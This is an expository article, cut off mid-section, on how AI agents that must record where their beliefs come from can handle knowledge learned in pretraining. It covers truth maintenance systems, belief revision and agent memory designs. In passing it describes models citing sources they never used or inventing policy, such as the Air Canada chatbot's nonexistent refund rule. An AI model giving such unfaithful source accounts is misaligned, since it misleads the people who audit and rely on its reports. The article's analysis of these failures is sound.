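# Pretrained knowledge in agents that must record where their beliefs come from

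## What a provenance record is and why pretrained knowledge lacks one

The provenance of a piece of information is its origin, and a provenance record is a written account of that origin. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for exchanging such records between computer systems, uses "provenance" to mean the record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data. Distinguishing the origin from the record is useful because every belief has an origin, but many have no record of it.

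Some AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps, calling tools along the way) are designed to accept a belief only if a record links it to an observation, such as a sensor reading, a database entry or a document that someone sent. A belief here is a proposition that the system stores or acts on as true. But many of these agents run on a large language model, which already holds many beliefs whose origins the agent's log doesn't record.

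Suppose a laboratory agent planning a distillation writes "ethanol boils at about 78 °C" in its plan. Its log contains the researcher's request, an inventory of the glassware and thermometer readings, none of which includes a boiling point. The figure is correct. The Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of ethanol (C2H5OH)* lists 78.29 °C at one atmosphere. But the agent never consulted that table or any other. Its language model had learned the figure during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus.

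A strict design would stop the agent here. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check on the values that an agent passes to its tools. Any value that should be derivable must come from the user's query or the recorded result of an earlier tool call. Otherwise, the check classifies the whole action as misaligned. Values that the agent has to compose, which would include the wording of an email, are exempt. An agent that sent "78" to a heater would presumably fail the check, even though 78 is right.

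### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the words that actually come next in the training corpus more probable. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then output from its weights alone, without a source document in its input.

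The training program adjusts the weights in batches of perhaps two thousand passages. For each batch, it calculates which way to move each weight to make those passages more probable on average, then moves nearly every weight slightly that way. It makes one combined change for the whole batch, not a separate one for each passage.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, model what one exposure to a fact contributes under Adam, a widely used rule for setting the size of these steps. Weight number $i$ moves, on average, by

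$$-\eta\,\frac{g_{f,i}}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales every step. The gradient $g_{f,i}$ is the rate at which the model's error on fact $f$ changes as weight $i$ changes. The term $v_i$ is an average of the squared gradients from recent batches. It makes provenance harder to record because how much a chemistry page changes a weight depends partly on the recipes and court judgments the model was trained on around the same time. Training adds all these changes into a running total, and the finished model contains that total but not the individual changes.

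Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model's belief in a fact builds up during training. They resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training text, and added 120 passages about invented things such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each time a batch contained one of these passages, the probability the model gave to the passage's facts jumped, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. In two of the three set-ups, the model met each passage ten times, a hundred steps apart, and the net gain was the sum of the ten jumps minus the losses in between. Exact repetition produced higher jumps than paraphrase but faster forgetting, so the two ended at about the same level. On this account, the strength of a belief depends partly on the pages that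 state the fact and partly on thousands of pages about other matters, which weaken it.

Small models usually need many exposures to a fact before they can recall it reliably. Lu and Zhang trained a model of about 42 million weights on a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text, mostly web pages, mixed with biographies of 20,000 fictitious people. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about ten and a hundred exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when invented facts were added to the training text of models with 360 million weights, learning grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling gave a similar improvement. Larger models probably need fewer exposures (Chang and colleagues measured a bigger gain per exposure in a model of 7 billion weights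 than in one of 1 billion). Still, the boiling point of ethanol must appear on a great many pages, and an unknown number of them together produced the model's belief about it.

A developer can still keep a list of which documents went into which batch, and OLMo's developers have published one. The list records what the model was trained on, but not what it came to believe or which documents led to each belief. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gives an example of the difference. A model with a billion weights was trained on the same set of documents a hundred times. Its recall of the facts in them peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed, while its ability to predict the text kept improving.

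Even finding out what a model was trained on takes a lot of work. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated OLMo 2's exposure to a given person, place or concept by running an exact string search for its name over the entire pretraining corpus. Such counts probably overstate exposure to any particular fact, since a page can name ethanol without giving its boiling point. Exposure also only loosely predicted what the model could answer. The largest version, with 32 billion weights, got nearly one in five multiple-choice questions wrong on text that it had demonstrably trained on, and got more than two in five right on events later than its release. Guessing must explain much of the second figure, but a guessed answer looks the same as any other. Ye and colleagues describe parametric knowledge as reconstructed when a question is asked, whereas a database would look it up. A database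 row can have a column for its source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier work as showing that no single weight encodes a fact, so there is no obvious place in a model to record a fact's source.

### Three meanings of "where did that come from?"

A researcher who asks the laboratory agent where it got the figure of 78 °C could be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one often doesn't help with another.

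The researcher may want to know the channel: did the figure come from the context or from the weights? The context is the text given to the model at the time of the question, including any documents and tool results. Developers often fill it deliberately, by a method called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the contrast in symbols. Without retrieval, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ is $P_\theta(a \mid q)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. With retrieval from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ it is

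$$P(a \mid q, \mathcal{D}) = \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} P_\theta(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, \mathcal{D})$$

that is, an average over documents $d$, weighted by how likely the search is to return each one. The weights $\theta$ are still there in every term. If the model pays no attention to what it is given, then $P_\theta(a \mid q, d)$ equals $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ for every document, the retrieval probabilities sum to one, and the formula collapses into the first. The answer is then wholly parametric, and the log looks exactly as it would if the model had read the documents with care. Brink and colleagues make the same point in words: retrieval exposes evidence to the model but cannot guarantee its use. The W3C standard allowed for this in 2013 with a homely example. A painter may mix some paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint, although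 the painter used it in the course of the work.

A researcher may instead want to know which documents caused the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls an answer to this a contributive attribution. Its counterfactual test removes a training document $s$ from the corpus $D$, retrains the model on the rest, and compares the results. One version measures how much the model's error on the original answer changes. Another looks at the content of the new answer. In the paper's example, the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Document $s$ was contributive if the model trained without it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", which is less precise, but not if it answers "3,475,000 metres", which is the same length in different units.

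Under the second version, no single page causes the model's belief in a well-known fact, even though the pages together do. If any one page that gives the boiling point of ethanol were removed, the retrained model would almost certainly still answer 78 °C, because so many other pages give it too. The first version avoids this problem by assigning a small share of influence to each of thousands of pages. That is closer to what happens in training, but it is rarely what people want when they ask for a source.

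Worledge and colleagues restrict contributive attribution to training documents. For agents, a wider sense that also counts documents in the prompt as possible causes is more useful. Brink and colleagues extend the term differently, applying it to whether a claim came from the context or the weights. That question is worth keeping separate from which document caused the claim, since a system can trace a claim to its weights without being able to identify the document responsible.

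The remaining possibility is that the researcher only wants something to check the figure against. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the claim, whether or not the model ever saw that source. Worledge and colleagues point out that such an attribution is independent of the model, because the same sources would support the same answer from a different system. The Particle Data Group's table corroborates the 78 °C figure even if it was never in the training corpus. A cause can also fail to support a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping in agents, gives the case of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without justifying it. An attribution is misleading when it presents a corroborating source as a cause. This happens with post-rationalised citations, where a system answers first and finds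 a supporting passage afterwards.

### What the records are for

Designers usually want provenance records for some later use, such as retracting beliefs. If a thermometer turns out to be badly calibrated, an agent that has recorded which conclusions rest on its readings can withdraw those and keep the others. Truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief, were designed for this. Parametric knowledge is hard to retract in this way, because a developer who learns that a chemistry website in the training corpus was full of errors has no list of the beliefs that came from it. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that further training is costly and that editing the weights directly tends to alter neighbouring knowledge unintentionally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large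 Language Models*, conclude that knowledge which must be updated or audited is better kept in an external store.

A provenance record also helps an agent avoid counting one source twice. Suppose the agent recalls that ethanol boils at 78 °C and fetches a web page that agrees. The recollection and the page are each ten times more likely to give 78 if 78 is right than if it is wrong. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds that 78 is right by a hundred. If the model learned the figure from that page, or from the handbook that the page copied, the factor stays at ten. The agent cannot tell which case it is in. This matters little for ethanol, but for an obscure claim that one website started and a dozen others repeated, the model's recollection and the search result that seems to confirm it may be the same piece of evidence.

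The third purpose is audit, which lets someone who was not there reconstruct a decision. Brink and colleagues cite the Air Canada case, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that a refund was available under a bereavement rule that did not exist, and the airline was liable. A label showing that the answer had not come from the airline's policy pages would have given someone a reason to check it. An audit often needs only the channel and a corroborating source. Retraction and guarding against double counting require the causes of a belief, so both are much harder to provide for knowledge in the weights.

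### When a label is honest

A provenance label is honest here if the system has evidence for everything the label states. This is narrower than the usual sense of "honest" in research on language models. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026), for example, calls a model honest if it says "I don't know" when its knowledge runs out. The laboratory agent knows the boiling point of ethanol, so it could be honest in that sense and still attach a source it never used.

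The agent could record the figure's source in several ways. It can't honestly write "Learned from the Particle Data Group's table", even if that happens to be true, because nothing available to it shows this. It can honestly write "Agrees with the Particle Data Group's table" if it has checked the table. It can also honestly write "From pretraining, documents unknown" if a complete log of the context contains neither the figure nor anything that would let the model work it out, since the figure must then have come from the weights. "From training" would be strictly more accurate, because later stages of training also change the weights, but pretraining is much more likely to be the source of a textbook constant. If the prompt included a page about ethanol, the agent could no longer rule out the context as the source in this way.

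The label "from pretraining, documents unknown" also gives a reader little information. The reader can learn from it that no observation backs the figure and that a check would be sensible, but not whether any document ever gave the figure. A model's weights can produce a rule, a date or a reference that no one ever wrote down, and the label would fit that invention as well as it fits the boiling point of ethanol.

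Who or what wrote the label also matters. Wang and colleagues sort the links in a provenance record by how they were made. The software around the model emits some as it runs, a person or another model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest about itself. They rank declared links as the weakest, since a model may cite a passage it did not use. If the laboratory agent writes "from pretraining" beside its 78 °C only because its instructions tell it to label every claim, that label is a declared link. It is honest only if something besides the model's own word supports it, such as a log that somebody can search for the number 78.

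## Truth maintenance systems and the dispute over recorded reasons

Programs that withdraw a belief when its support fails are decades older than language models. Jon Doyle published the best-known early design in 1979 as a "truth maintenance system". He later called it a reason maintenance system, which is a better name because the program tracks reasons and cannot check whether anything is true. A second program, the problem solver, draws inferences and sends a record of each one to the maintenance system, which then works out which beliefs still have support. The system withdraws any belief that has no recorded reason, so a fact that a language model learned in pretraining, without a record of why it should be believed, fits awkwardly into it.

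### How Doyle's system retracts a belief

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) gives a simplified formal account of the 1979 program. Each proposition has a node, which the program marks IN (currently believed) or OUT (not believed). OUT is weaker than false, since a proposition and its negation can both be OUT if nothing supports either. A justification is a triple $(I, O, c)$ of an in-list $I$, an out-list $O$ and the node $c$ it supports. It is valid when every node in $I$ is IN and every node in $O$ is OUT. A node is IN exactly when it has a valid justification that does not lead back to the node itself.

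Suppose the laboratory agent is distilling a mixture of ethanol and water, and the thermometer at the top of the still reads 78 °C. The agent could hold five nodes:

| Node | Proposition | Justification | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | The log contains a reading of 78 °C | $(\{\}, \{\}, L)$ | IN |
| $M$ | The thermometer is miscalibrated | none | OUT |
| $H$ | The vapour is at 78 °C | $(\{L\}, \{M\}, H)$ | IN |
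| $B$ | Ethanol boils at about 78 °C | $(\{\}, \{\}, B)$ | IN |
| $V$ | The vapour is mostly ethanol | $(\{H, B\}, \{\}, V)$ | IN |

Nodes $L$ and $B$ are premises because both lists in each one's justification are empty, so those justifications are always valid. $H$ is an assumption, which in Doyle's terms is a node whose current justification depends on some other node being OUT. The agent believes the vapour is at 78 °C only as long as it has no evidence that the thermometer is faulty.

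Now a technician puts the thermometer in melting ice, finds that it reads five degrees high, and tells the agent. The agent enters $M$ as a premise, so $M$ goes IN. That invalidates the only justification for $H$, so $H$ goes OUT, and so does $V$, which depends on it. $L$ stays IN because the log still contains the reading, and $B$ stays IN because it never depended on the thermometer. If a second, accurate thermometer had given the same temperature, $H$ would have had another justification and stayed IN. The program also keeps invalid justifications. If the technician turns out to have tested the wrong thermometer, the agent deletes its reason for $M$, and $H$ and $V$ come back IN without being derived again.

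### The boiling point as a premise and as an assumption

The agent recalled the boiling point and has nothing to put on the belief's in-list, so the easy option is to enter it as a premise. This is harmless if the figure is right, but suppose the model had transposed the digits and recalled 87 °C. The researcher boils pure ethanol at one atmosphere, and an accurate thermometer reads 78 °C. The problem solver detects that the two figures cannot both be right and marks a contradiction.

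Doyle's program handles contradictions with a routine called dependency-directed backtracking, which traces a contradiction to the assumptions beneath it, picks one, and defeats it by supplying a justification for a node on that assumption's out-list. The routine never removes a premise. If the agent holds the contents of the flask and the pressure as premises too, the only assumption left is $H$, and the only way to defeat $H$ is to bring $M$ IN. So the program records that the thermometer is miscalibrated, and the new justification for $M$ lists the misremembered boiling point among its grounds. The program therefore drops the observation, which had a recorded origin, and keeps the recollection, which had none.

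The problem solver could still delete the premise from outside, but the backtracking routine would not direct it to do so. If the contradiction had rested only on premises, Doyle's program would not have resolved it.

Doyle's 1992 paper contains a better form for such a belief. The agent enters it as

$$(\{\}, \{C\}, B)$$

where $C$ is the proposition that something has directly challenged $B$. The boiling point is now an assumption, which the agent holds until a challenge arrives. When the thermometer disagrees, the backtracking routine has two candidates to defeat, $B$ and $H$, and the error can be corrected.

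The routine still has to pick the right assumption to give up. It prefers assumptions that do not rest on other assumptions, but both of these fit that description. Doyle lists several things that might make one belief harder to give up than another, including how specific it is, how probable it is and how much authority its source has. A calibration history gives some basis for judging a thermometer's authority, but the recollection has no known source to judge.

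### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's program records only the immediate grounds of each belief and keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) attached to every node a label listing the sets of assumptions, called environments, under which the node holds. He also separated the decision to assume something from the thing assumed, which suits the ethanol case. Let $P$ be the decision to trust the model's recollection of the boiling point, and $T$ the decision to trust the thermometer. Then $B$ has the label $\{\{P\}\}$, $H$ has $\{\{T\}\}$, and $V$, which depends on both, has $\{\{P, T\}\}$.

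A premise in this notation has the label $\{\{\}\}$. Its one environment is empty, so the node holds whatever is assumed, which is not true of a recalled figure.

If the agent then looks up the Particle Data Group's table and makes the decision $D$ to trust it, the label of $B$ becomes $\{\{P\}, \{D\}\}$ and that of $V$ becomes $\{\{P, T\}, \{D, T\}\}$. The conclusions that would survive without the model's memory are the nodes that have an environment without $P$, which now include the conclusion about the vapour.

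Contradictions also cause less disruption. If the recalled and measured figures disagree, the program records $\{P, T\}$ as a "nogood", a combination of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes every environment that contains it. The agent can still draw conclusions from the recollection alone and from the thermometer alone, and compare them. De Kleer worked partly on faulty electronic circuits, where each assumption was that some component worked, and contradictions narrowed down which one had failed.

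If the single assumption $P$ covers everything the model recalls, one disagreement about ethanol makes every recalled fact incompatible with the thermometer reading. If each recalled fact has its own assumption, the conflict affects only the facts involved, but nobody can withdraw everything learned from one bad website in a single step. That would take one assumption for each source, and pretraining does not preserve which facts came from which source.

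Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a ledger for AI research agents in which each claim lists the sets of evidence that would suffice for it, much as in de Kleer's labels, and used synthetic research records to measure the effect of faulty links. When they deleted 5% of the true links, the ledger let through 17.2% of the statements it should have blocked after a correction. Spurious links at a rate of 10% let 23.4% through, because a claim with a false second line of support still appears supported after the real one fails. The ledger did not flag links that nobody had registered. The percentages depend on how the records were generated, but the direction is what one would expect. A belief in the weights lacks every link to a document, and an agent that fills the gap with a guessed source adds a spurious link.

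### Counting the evidence

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which the computer scientist Pei Wang designed, has no unretractable premises. Every belief is open to revision and has two numbers computed from evidence. If $w$ is the amount of evidence bearing on a statement and $w^+$ the part of it that is positive, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}$$

The frequency $f$ is the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence $c$ measures how stable that share is. The constant $k$ sets how fast confidence grows. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses $k = 1$.

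Suppose the agent tests ten bottles labelled "ethanol" and the contents of nine boil at about 78 °C. For the statement that liquid from such bottles boils at 78 °C, the frequency is $f = 9/10 = 0.9$ and the confidence is $c = 10/11 \approx 0.91$. If the contents of ninety out of a hundred bottles boiled at that temperature, the frequency would be the same, but the confidence would be $100/101 \approx 0.99$. One more failure would lower the frequency to 0.82 after ten tests, but only to 0.89 after a hundred.

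Nobody knows $w$ for the recalled boiling point, and the notation can represent a small amount of evidence but not an unknown amount. The number of web pages that give the figure would be a poor substitute for $w$, since many copy one another. The model's own probability doesn't supply it either, because 0.9 fits nine cases out of ten as well as nine thousand out of ten thousand. Setting $w$ to zero gives a confidence of zero and a frequency of $0/0$, which is undefined.

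Software tends to fill the gap with a default. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) describes an implementation that gives a belief entered without numbers a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. Solving $0.9 = w/(w+1)$ gives $w = 9$, so an agent that entered a recollection this way would credit it with no exceptions and nine confirmations that nobody observed.

The system also guards against counting evidence twice. Li and colleagues explain that it gives every input an identifier and that each conclusion inherits the identifiers of its premises, up to a maximum number, but that it does not track what each piece of evidence contributed. The system blocks any inference that would combine two beliefs sharing an identifier. In Brady's worked example, the engine derives "robins are animals" from inputs 1 and 2 and labels the conclusion with both numbers. The conclusion has a confidence of 0.81, lower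 than the 0.9 of either input.

This safeguard cannot detect when an agent counts both its recollection and the web page that the recollection came from. Each gets a new identifier, so the system pools them as 18 pieces of evidence and raises confidence from 0.90 to about 0.95.

### Harman's case against keeping reasons

All of these programs are built on the assumption that reasons are worth recording. The philosopher Gilbert Harman disputed this in *Change in View* (1986), and Feldman (1989) sets out the argument in a review of the book. A foundations theory of belief requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief that lacks an adequate one. People mostly cannot remember their justifications, so the theory implies, implausibly, that they should give up most of their beliefs. Harman also thought that people should not try to remember their justifications,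 because doing so would clutter their minds. He preferred a coherence theory, on which people should drop a belief only if they come to think that their reasons for it were no good.

The conclusion is attractive for language models because an agent that discarded every belief without a recorded reason would lose most of what makes a language model useful. But the argument was about people, and parts of it don't apply well to language models.

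Harman's worry about clutter concerns the limits of human memory, and *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) challenges his principle even for people. Developers have disk space to spare, but they lack the link from documents to beliefs. Harman also relied on psychological findings that people rarely remember their reasons and often keep a belief after its original basis has been discredited. Doyle replies that people who build reasoning programs want them to be useful, and that a program may be more useful because it reasons unlike a person.

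Harman's rule of holding a belief until there is a reason to drop it is also appealing partly because experience tests people's beliefs. Someone who has believed for twenty years that ethanol boils at 78 °C has had many chances to be corrected. A deployed model usually has fixed weights, and a correction in one conversation does not reach the next unless somebody stores it. The lack of a challenge is evidence for a belief only if a challenge would have left a trace. Doyle's assumption form can meet this condition if the agent keeps node $C$ in a lasting log and people report errors to it.

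### Reading reasons off a ranking of beliefs

The best-developed coherence theory is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a state of belief as a set of propositions $K$, with no record of reasons. Expansion adds a proposition. Contraction removes one, and Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, gives the example of discovering that a measuring instrument is malfunctioning. Revision adds a proposition $\alpha$ while keeping the set consistent, which amounts to giving up the negation of $\alpha$ first and then adding $\alpha$:

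$$K * \alpha = (K \div \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

Someone who has to give up "A and B" can drop A or drop B, and logic alone does not determine which. AGM makes the choice with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, removing less entrenched beliefs first.

Gärdenfors argued that this ranking makes recorded reasons superfluous. In his example, which Doyle retells, a person believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If the person gives up the belief about rain, the ranking determines whether the person also gives up the belief about the hat, and if so, rain was the reason for that belief.

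This matters for language models because it suggests a way to recover unrecorded reasons, by removing one belief and seeing which others are lost. At best, though, the test shows which beliefs depend on other beliefs, not which documents they came from. Doyle also found that if two independent and equally entrenched beliefs each support a third, removing either leaves the third in place, so the test identifies neither as a reason. Retraining a model without one of the many pages about ethanol fails to identify a source for the same reason.

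Gärdenfors also thought that tracking sources takes far more effort than it is worth, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle answers that Gärdenfors never compared the resources each approach needs. In the worst case, the time needed to update beliefs from reasons without out-lists grows with the cube of the number of beliefs. With out-lists it grows exponentially, but so does the time needed for revision by a fixed ranking, and a ranking that captured people's reasons would need updating whenever those reasons changed. Almeida and Casals (2026), in their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, also judge exact AGM revision infeasible for large applications.

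The argument that records are too burdensome to keep depends on a condition that is a bigger problem in this setting. In the passage that Doyle quotes, Gärdenfors says that most beliefs will stay justified "as long as we do not introduce new beliefs without justification". This assumes some care in accepting new beliefs, and pretraining provides little. A person can reject a hoax when they read it, but a pretraining step makes the text of a hoax more probable just as it does the text of a handbook. Developers filter the corpus beforehand, but they remove junk pages rather than check each claim.

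Doyle left open whether the two theories were fundamentally the same. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proved that they are mathematically equivalent. The choice between reasons and rankings therefore looks more like a choice of notation, but the equivalence probably doesn't help with pretrained knowledge, where the developer starts with neither reasons nor rankings. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, reject the AGM starting point altogether. They argue that a set of beliefs and the logical relations among them are not enough to determine how the set should change, and that a proper theory must include the arguments behind the beliefs. On their view, even a complete list of what a model believes would not be enough to determine how to correct it.

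### Beliefs whose evidence is forgotten

Philosophers use the term "problem of forgotten evidence" for the question of whether a belief can stay justified after the believer has lost all trace of why they adopted it. Alvin Goldman held that justification depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief, even if the believer can no longer identify that process. Two agents could have identical logs even though one runs on a model that learned the boiling point from handbooks and the other on a model that learned it from a page of invented trivia that happened to be right. On a view like Goldman's, the first belief may be justified and the second not. That may well be correct, but neither agent could tell which case it was in, so neither could honestly record the difference in a provenance label.

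Feldman's answer is more useful to someone designing an agent. He objects that Harman overlooked the obvious possibility that people often acquire a new justification after losing the old one. Feldman no longer knew why he had first come to believe that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he thought the belief was justified because he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He contrasts this with believing that it will be sunny for next Sunday's picnic, with no forecast and no record of being right about such things. That belief is unjustified, even though nothing has yet counted against it.

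This argument carries over to a language model better than Harman's does, because the new justification does not draw on the original evidence at all. It makes no difference whether the believer forgot the source or never stored it. Suppose the developers ask the model for the boiling points of a hundred common solvents, check the answers against a handbook, and find 96 correct. The agent can then enter its belief about ethanol as

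$$(\{Q, S\}, \{C\}, B)$$

where $Q$ is the logged fact that the model gave 78 °C when asked, $S$ is the test result, and $C$ is again the proposition that something has challenged $B$. The in-list is no longer empty, and each item on it has a record that someone can inspect. The test also has a known $w$ of 100, although it counts cases of this model recalling boiling points and not measurements of ethanol.

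Such a record supports only claims like those in the test. Lu and Zhang found that recall depends heavily on how often a fact appeared in training, so a score on common solvents is weak evidence about a compound that only a few pages mention. An obscure boiling point may be more like Feldman's picnic example than his governor example. The score also applies to only one version of the model, so if the developers retrain it, they have to rerun the test before the agent can put $S$ on an in-list.

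## Agent memories that link each belief to evidence

In Doyle's truth maintenance system, the problem solver supplied a justification with every inference, so the system did not have to find the reasons for a belief. An agent that learns from conversation is not given these justifications, so it has to split what a user writes into separate beliefs and record what each one is based on. In the agent memories of 2025 and 2026, a language model usually does this, drawing on its pretrained knowledge.

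An agent memory is a store outside the model where an agent keeps what it learned in one session for use in later ones. Suppose a researcher sends the laboratory agent this message: "Dana distilled the ethanol from batch 12 on Tuesday. The thermometer stayed at 78 the whole time."

### From message to answer in Eywa

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory that stores evidence before it forms any belief. It saves the researcher's message word for word, along with the sender, time and session. Later steps cannot edit this record, although the user can have it deleted. A detector made of fixed rules and a small name recogniser then marks dates, names, sums of money, version numbers and similar items. In this message, it would mark "Dana" and "Tuesday".

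Next, a language model reads the message and proposes candidate facts. Each candidate must pass four checks. Its wording must overlap with the message. Any exact values, such as dates and sums, must match those in the message. Its subject must appear in the message or among the entities already recorded in Eywa. It must also keep any negation or uncertainty, so that "may have distilled" does not become "distilled". Eywa stores each candidate that passes as a belief linked to the original message.

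A month later, someone asks what temperature batch 12 distilled at. Eywa finds the relevant beliefs without calling a language model. Fixed rules sort the question by type, several searches (by meaning, keyword, date and entity) each return a ranked list, and a formula merges the lists. A language model then writes the answer from the top results under one of three policies. The strict policy allows only direct evidence. The balanced policy also allows clear implications of the stored beliefs, but no outside knowledge. The advanced policy allows "ordinary common-knowledge bridges", which explicitly permits pretrained knowledge. The log fields that Joshi lists include the policy and the beliefs supplied to the model, but none of them shows which parts of an answer came from such a bridge.

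The model used for extraction makes a large difference to accuracy. Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, correctly answered 69% of 1,540 questions about long conversations when it had written the memory itself, and 80% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written it. Both memories came from the same conversations, so the gap reflects what each model extracted from them.

### How an assumption acquires a source

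A link from a belief to a message shows where extraction started, but the belief may contain details that weren't in the message. Suppose a model extracts "Dana distilled pure ethanol from batch 12 on Tuesday" from a researcher's message that never included the word "pure". The model added it because it had learned in pretraining that ethanol boils at about 78 °C, and the thermometer reading matched. The word may also be wrong, because a mixture of roughly 95% ethanol and 5% water boils at almost the same temperature.

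This candidate would probably pass all four checks. Nearly all its words appear in the message, the day matches, Dana appears, and the message contains no negation that the candidate could have dropped. Eywa would store the belief with the researcher's message as its only source. If someone asked whether batch 12 was dry enough for a reaction that water would spoil, even the strict policy would permit a yes, because the stored belief counts as direct evidence. The policy excludes outside knowledge from the answering step, but here that knowledge entered earlier, during extraction.

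Eywa keeps the message, so anyone who follows the link can see that "pure" is missing from it. An accurate provenance label for this belief would be "a language model's reading of the researcher's message", ideally with the model's name and version, rather than "the researcher said so".

The closest thing to a test for such additions is an audit in which Eywa's checks rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, mostly for too little overlap or for invented values. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 121 contained something their source did not. About two-thirds of the candidates had no exact value to compare, and in the main run's database only 59 of 2,541 stored facts had one. Eywa therefore relied on its other three checks for almost everything it stored, and those checks can miss an added word like "pure". Joshi acknowledges that the exact-value check is only one safeguard and does not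 verify the meaning of the remaining facts.

### Facts, opinions and reflection in Hindsight

In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) try to separate what an agent has observed from what it believes. Their system, Hindsight, sorts memories into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, opinions, and "observations". Despite the name, an "observation" is a summary that a language model writes about a person or thing from facts already in the store, not an input from outside.

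Hindsight also uses a language model to extract the facts and decide which kind each one is. The model writes two to five long facts per conversation, each with text fields for what happened, when, where, who was involved and why. The researcher's message gives no place or reason. The prompt requires a place only where one applies, but it also requires as much detail as possible, including motives and significance. A model could easily fill those two fields with "in the laboratory" and "to purify the ethanol". Hindsight would store these reasonable guesses as parts of a fact about the world. The published format has no field that explicitly identifies the source message, so a guess is harder to check in Hindsight than in Eywa.

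The same model marks some facts as causes of others and writes the summaries in the background. The instructions for the summaries rule out assumptions and judgements, but one of the examples of a good summary line, "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach", looks more like a judgement than a fact.

When a question arrives, Hindsight runs four searches, and a small neural network reorders the results. A language model then writes an answer in a configured style, which can be more or less sceptical, literal or empathetic. In the step that matters most for provenance, a further prompt then has the model pick out any opinions in the agent's own answer, rewrite them in the first person and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Hindsight stores these opinions as memories.

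Suppose someone asks about batch 12, and the agent answers that the ethanol is pure. Hindsight might then store "I believe batch 12 is pure ethanol because it distilled at 78 °C", with a confidence of 0.9. The thermometer reading came from the researcher. The inference also needs the boiling point of ethanol, which came from the model's weights and isn't in the record, so tracing the opinion back would lead only to the researcher's message.

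Hindsight can revise its confidence in an opinion when it receives new facts. A language model classifies each fact as reinforcing, weakening or contradicting the opinion, or as unrelated to it. The program adds a fixed amount to the confidence score for reinforcement, subtracts the same amount for weakening, and subtracts twice that amount for contradiction. If the researcher reads the agent's answer and replies, "Since batch 12 is pure, I'll use it tomorrow", the model could classify this as reinforcement, and the agent's confidence would rise because a person had repeated its own claim.

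On 500 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions, Hindsight with a 20-billion-weight open model scored 83.6%. The same model scored 39.0% without Hindsight when given the full history. But the judge marks only the final answers, so an invented motive in the memory store can lower the score only if a question depends on it.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, try to limit the damage from early conclusions by storing the alternatives too. Their example is an agent that meets several timeouts from a web service, stores the conclusion that the service has failed, and stops trying it. The agent then never finds out that the service was only limiting requests for a while. Their system, BeliefMem, would store both explanations, each with a probability $p$. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports one of them, its probability becomes

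$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\bigr)$$

For batch 12, BeliefMem might store "pure ethanol" at 0.6 and "ethanol with some water" at 0.3. New evidence for purity with $\Delta = 0.5$ would raise the 0.6 to 0.8. Storing both candidates is better than storing "pure ethanol" alone, because the agent can see that the purity is in doubt. But the agent's language model chooses the candidates and sets their initial probabilities, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.6 comes from the thermometer and how much from pretraining.

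### Retraction along supplied links: PACMI

Linking a belief to a message lets someone check that belief. Withdrawing the conclusions drawn from it also requires links between beliefs, like those in Doyle's in-lists. Two systems from October 2026 add these links.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their design as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. Suppose the laboratory agent holds three linked memories:

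- "The still's thermometer is accurate" supports "Batch 12 distilled at 78 °C".
- The agent used "Batch 12 distilled at 78 °C" in deciding "Clean the lenses with batch 12".

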